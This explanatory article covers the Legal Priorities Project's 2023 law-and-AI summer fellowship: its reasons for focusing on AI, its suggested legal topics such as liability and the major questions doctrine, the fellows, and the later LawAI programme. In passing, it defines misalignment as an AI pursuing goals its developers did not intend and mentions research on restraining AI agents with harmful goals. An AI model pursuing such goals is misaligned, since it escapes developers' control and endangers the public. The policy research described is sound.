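By 2023 LPP wanted almost every fellow to work on AI, and it would consider projects on other existential risks only in exceptional cases. Its call for applications, which LatestLaws reposted, explained in one sentence that recent events, including "rapid advances towards transformative AI", had led LPP to focus more on the technology's risks. LPP's annual report for 2022, which the EA Forum dates to 2 May 2023, gives a fuller explanation, but for LPP's research as a whole. The report's short plan for the fellowship did not mention AI. It is fairly safe to infer that the same reasons applied to the fellowship.

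### LPP's five reasons

The most important reason was timing. The Legal Priorities Project wrote that people now expected transformative AI much sooner, because of recent breakthroughs and several kinds of analysis. It admitted it had not foreseen this change two and a half years earlier.

LPP also thought researchers increasingly agreed on what would reduce the risk. Its examples were safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous behaviour, and compute governance, which regulates the specialised hardware that developers need to train advanced models. This agreement made legal research more useful, because lawyers can do more once there is a specific measure to draft or defend in court.

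A third reason was that AI was getting attention from officials and legal academics after the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. LPP thought officials might start to take seriously the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Or they might notice only how powerful the technology was, and lock in policies that made it more dangerous. In both cases, good legal advice would be more valuable than before.

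LPP gave the surge of interest in AI as a reason for choosing it, but one of LPP's own criteria for choosing problems was that they be neglected. By that standard, the interest should have counted against AI. The best reply is probably that officials were paying attention to AI in general, while few lawyers were studying its most extreme risks.

The other two reasons concerned LPP's longtermist work. LPP found that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to longtermist causes. It also expected diminishing returns from general research on protecting future generations, because it believed it had already made that case well. This was LPP's own assessment, though its research had informed the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations,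 a document that brings together states' existing obligations.

The collapse of FTX was a reason to present the work differently, but it did not make AI more dangerous or future people less important. Diminishing returns were a reason to leave an old subject, but they would have supported a move to biological risks just as well. Without the three reasons about AI itself, LPP would have had a case for becoming narrower and less openly longtermist, but little case for choosing AI.

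Funding may also have been a reason, although LPP did not list it as one. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 LPP had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm. That was about as much as LPP spent in all of 2022. Open Philanthropy classed its grant for the fellowship under its work on risks from advanced AI, and it is unclear whether anyone would have paid for a broader edition.

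### Why short timelines favoured US law and faster reports

If transformative AI arrives soon, a company already in the lead will probably build it, and LPP thought this would most likely be a US company. American law could bind such a company most directly. If the technology takes decades, companies elsewhere have time to catch up, and it is harder to guess whose law will matter.

The Legal Priorities Project therefore planned to spend more time on US questions, such as how to treat Section 230, the statute that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. It planned to keep studying other countries' laws and international law, which might still have some influence on how companies develop AI.

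Short timelines also made academic publishing look slow. LPP's researchers had done most of the work on two papers in 2021, but the papers weren't accepted until 2022, one by a law review and the other for an edited book, and publication was still to come. A report can reach an official within weeks and answer the question that official has. LPP said it would keep its standards of review, but it cut back on projects meant partly to build the field over a longer period, such as surveys of law professors.

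A more speculative idea, which LPP called the "Most Important Case Hypothesis", also supported focusing on AI. The hypothesis is that a law's total effect on society may depend mainly on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, rather than on how well it works on average. For example, a liability rule might complicate thousands of ordinary software disputes and still be worth having if it prevented one catastrophic release. LPP wanted to ask forecasters how particular laws would change the probability of particular disasters. It accepted that this would be difficult and that the hypothesis might be wrong. The obvious danger is that researchers will focus on the wrong disaster and therefore choose the wrong law.

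### The nine suggested topics

The call, the Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, listed nine possible topics. Three were about paying for harm or preventing it through the courts:

- tort liability, including strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities
- product liability
- the role of litigation in reducing risks from transformative AI

A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue for compensation. Usually the victim has to show that the defendant was careless, which is hard when nobody has settled what careful AI development looks like. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A fellow could have asked whether it should also apply to training or releasing transformative AI. Product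 liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products, but lawyers disagree about when software counts as a product.

LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* explains that liability is attractive mainly because courts can wait for harm to happen and fit the remedy to the facts, while the threat of having to pay encourages companies to be careful in advance. Liability is weakest for the risks LPP cared about most, because a company cannot pay for damage worth far more than everything it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. It could still help if it made companies more careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

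Three topics were about what the US government could do: First Amendment issues, the major questions doctrine, and the legal powers that federal agencies already have. The First Amendment restricts laws that limit speech, and courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. If a rule targets what a model may say, a court will probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Rules unrelated to content, such as security requirements for data centres, may not affect speech at all, and if they do, they face an easier test. A fellow who worked out early which test a rule would face could help legislators choose a version of the policy that courts would uphold.

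The international topic was the design of a new organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or CERN. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and a similar body for AI would check what others were building. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. A CERN for AI would do its own research, perhaps on safety.

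The inspection model requires something that inspectors can track. Algorithms are harder to track than uranium, but LawAI argues that computing hardware is unusually easy to detect and count, and that only a few companies make the most important parts. The Legal Priorities Project was also working on the subject, and after the call it posted a literature review of models and proposals for international AI institutions.

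Another topic was how different jurisdictions influence the development and spread of transformative AI. This was a useful check on LPP's preference for US law. A large market can shape products made elsewhere if companies find it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere, as has happened with European data protection law. The last topic was a syllabus that others could use to teach a course on law and transformative AI.

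### How the major questions doctrine could defeat an AI rule

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and many of the statutes granting those powers are old. Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that an agency lacks the power to decide a matter of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it. Zoldan (2023) therefore classifies the doctrine as a "clear statement rule".

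Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, decided that companies needed a licence to train very powerful AI models. In 1938, Congress extended the FTC's powers to cover unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency could argue that releasing a dangerous model without proper testing is unfair to the public, and that licences are the only reliable way to stop it. This argument is reasonable because "unfair" is a broad word, and Congress presumably chose it so that the agency could deal with practices nobody had thought of yet.

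An AI company sues, arguing that the licences raise a major question because they would let the FTC decide who may build one of the world's most valuable technologies, a power it has never claimed in more than a century. If the court agrees, a reasonable reading of "unfair" is no longer enough, and the FTC has to show "clear congressional authorization". It would struggle, because neither law mentions AI or gives the agency a system for licensing new technologies. The court would strike down the rule without deciding whether licences were a good idea, and the FTC would have to ask Congress for a new law.

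*Constitutional Collision*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB, uses the same 1914 statute to make a related point about state laws. A court might doubt that such an old act lets a federal agency override a state's rules for an AI tool that came out last year.

The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022 to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Justice Elena Kagan dissented. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* quotes her argument that Congress gives agencies broad powers so that they can respond to big new problems. Defenders of the doctrine reply that a Congress that had never heard of a technology cannot have decided who should regulate it.

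Brookings goes further and argues that the doctrine would constrain even an expert agency that Congress had explicitly told to deal with AI. That seems too strong, since a specific statute could give the clear permission that courts want. The worry is more convincing for measures that Congress did not think to include in the statute, and with AI there could be many of those.

It is also hard to predict when a court will apply the doctrine. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that the doctrine has no precise definition and has changed over time. A rule for the five largest AI developers might look narrow to one judge and enormous to another. The FTC would face less legal risk if it sued a single company for lying about its safety tests, because that is much closer to its normal work.

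The topic became more important after the fellowship. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so agencies lost that deference in ordinary cases too. The New Lines Institute (2024) responded by recommending that Congress create an AI agency with explicit but somewhat flexible powers. Leaving regulation to the states might not avoid the problem, because Zoldan expected state courts to adopt the major questions doctrine as well.

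### The 2023 fellows

LPP does not seem to have published a full list of the 2023 fellows. Public sources clearly identify only Kevin Frazier, who LawAI confirms completed the fellowship that year. The call asked for graduate students, PhD candidates and postdocs. Frazier was not an obvious match, since he had clerked for the chief justice of Montana and was about to become an assistant professor at St. Thomas University in Miami.

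On his CV, Frazier describes the fellowship as work with an international group of scholars on how AI affects democratic institutions. That was not one of the nine topics, so LPP did treat its list as flexible at least once. In *Kevin T. Frazier*, St. Thomas University describes the work more broadly as research on regulating AI.

The open-source syllabus that LawAI credits to Frazier matches the last topic on the list, but he may have written it for his new job. According to his CV (Frazier, 2024), that job included teaching the university's first course on law and AI. In January 2024, he also published an article on AI, democracy and the integrity of news. Its subject is close to the fellowship's, but the publication list does not connect the two. He stayed on as a research affiliate, so he could have done some of this work after the summer.

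Matteo Pistillo, a former corporate lawyer, may also have been in the cohort. His LawAI profile describes him as a former summer fellow who co-wrote a paper on compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The profile does not give the year of his fellowship.

LawAI later published work on several of the 2023 topics, including agencies' existing powers (July 2024) and the limits of liability (August 2024). This is evidence that LPP chose subjects it cared about, but the fellows' contribution is unclear because the publication list does not indicate which work began in the fellowship.

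### From LPP to the Institute for Law & AI

LPP was still posting under its old name in autumn 2023, but by February 2024 it was advertising the next fellowship as the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that the organisation had explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time. It also saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on AI, so it decided to work only on that.

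This account is simpler than the one in the annual report for 2022. It still gives the importance of AI as a reason and adds the lack of good research, but leaves out FTX, the cooler reception for longtermism and the diminishing returns. The mission has also changed. LPP wanted to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish, while LawAI aims to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law". An organisation that worked only on AI needed a new description anyway, but the new wording also suits an audience that had grown wary of longtermism.

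### The fellowship since 2023

The 2024 fellowship kept the $10,000 stipend and most of the themes. LawAI's *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* combined tort and product liability into one topic and put the major questions doctrine under the topic on agencies' powers. There was no longer a syllabus. The new topics included EU law, insurance for AI risks, and how agencies can update their rules as technology changes.

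A reader asked whether LawAI would publish a collection of the fellows' work, and LawAI replied that it had no specific plans to. Some fellows might write for the public, and others might produce internal notes or private papers for particular organisations. Private work may be the best way to help a busy official, but it makes the programme difficult for outsiders to assess.

By 2025 the fellowship had three tracks: US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers. Legal Frontiers fellows study ideas for dealing with problems that more advanced AI may create. One such idea is "law-following AI", or designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions. In its call for the 2025 US track, LawAI replaced the fixed stipend with $1,500 a week and added a week together in Washington.

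LawAI reported 638 applications in 2024 and 6,089 in 2025. The 2025 total covers all of its seasonal fellowships. The summer programme received 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 2024 figure, and the rest were probably for the first winter edition. The 2024 figure was about a quarter lower than the 864 applications LPP had reported for 2023, despite the earlier deadline. Summer applications grew a little less than sixfold from 2023 to 2025.

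LawAI published an average score of 9.6 for how likely the 2025 EU fellows were to recommend the programme, but no scores for the other two tracks. Some participants were already well into their careers. The featured alumni include Alexandra Jumper, who had been a lawyer at the US State Department and is now a researcher at LawAI, and Henry Thompson, an economics professor who used the fellowship to study how budgets and government penalties might restrain AI agents with harmful goals.

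LawAI lists the current terms, for summer 2027, on its *Seasonal Fellowships* page and the pages for each track. All three tracks last ten weeks, and applications are due by 29 January 2027.

| | US | EU Law | Legal Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14 June–20 August | 28 June–3 September | 14 June–20 August |
| Weekly pay | $2,000 | £1,000 | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the EU or UK |
| Relocation payment | $10,000 | £7,000 | Extra stipends possible |
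| Main location | Washington, DC | Cambridge, UK | Remote |

A fellow on the US track earns $20,000 over the summer, twice the 2023 stipend, not counting any relocation payment. LawAI now strongly encourages fellows on the US and EU tracks to attend in person, but will consider remote work for people with good reasons, such as family commitments.

Applicants for the US track need a strong understanding of relevant American law, while Legal Frontiers is open to exceptional people from fields such as economics and computer science. On its general page, LawAI asks applicants for the EU track for experience of law in the EU, but on the page for that track it describes this experience as desirable, not required. According to the EU track page, LawAI may use AI tools to help review applications, but a member of staff makes every decision.
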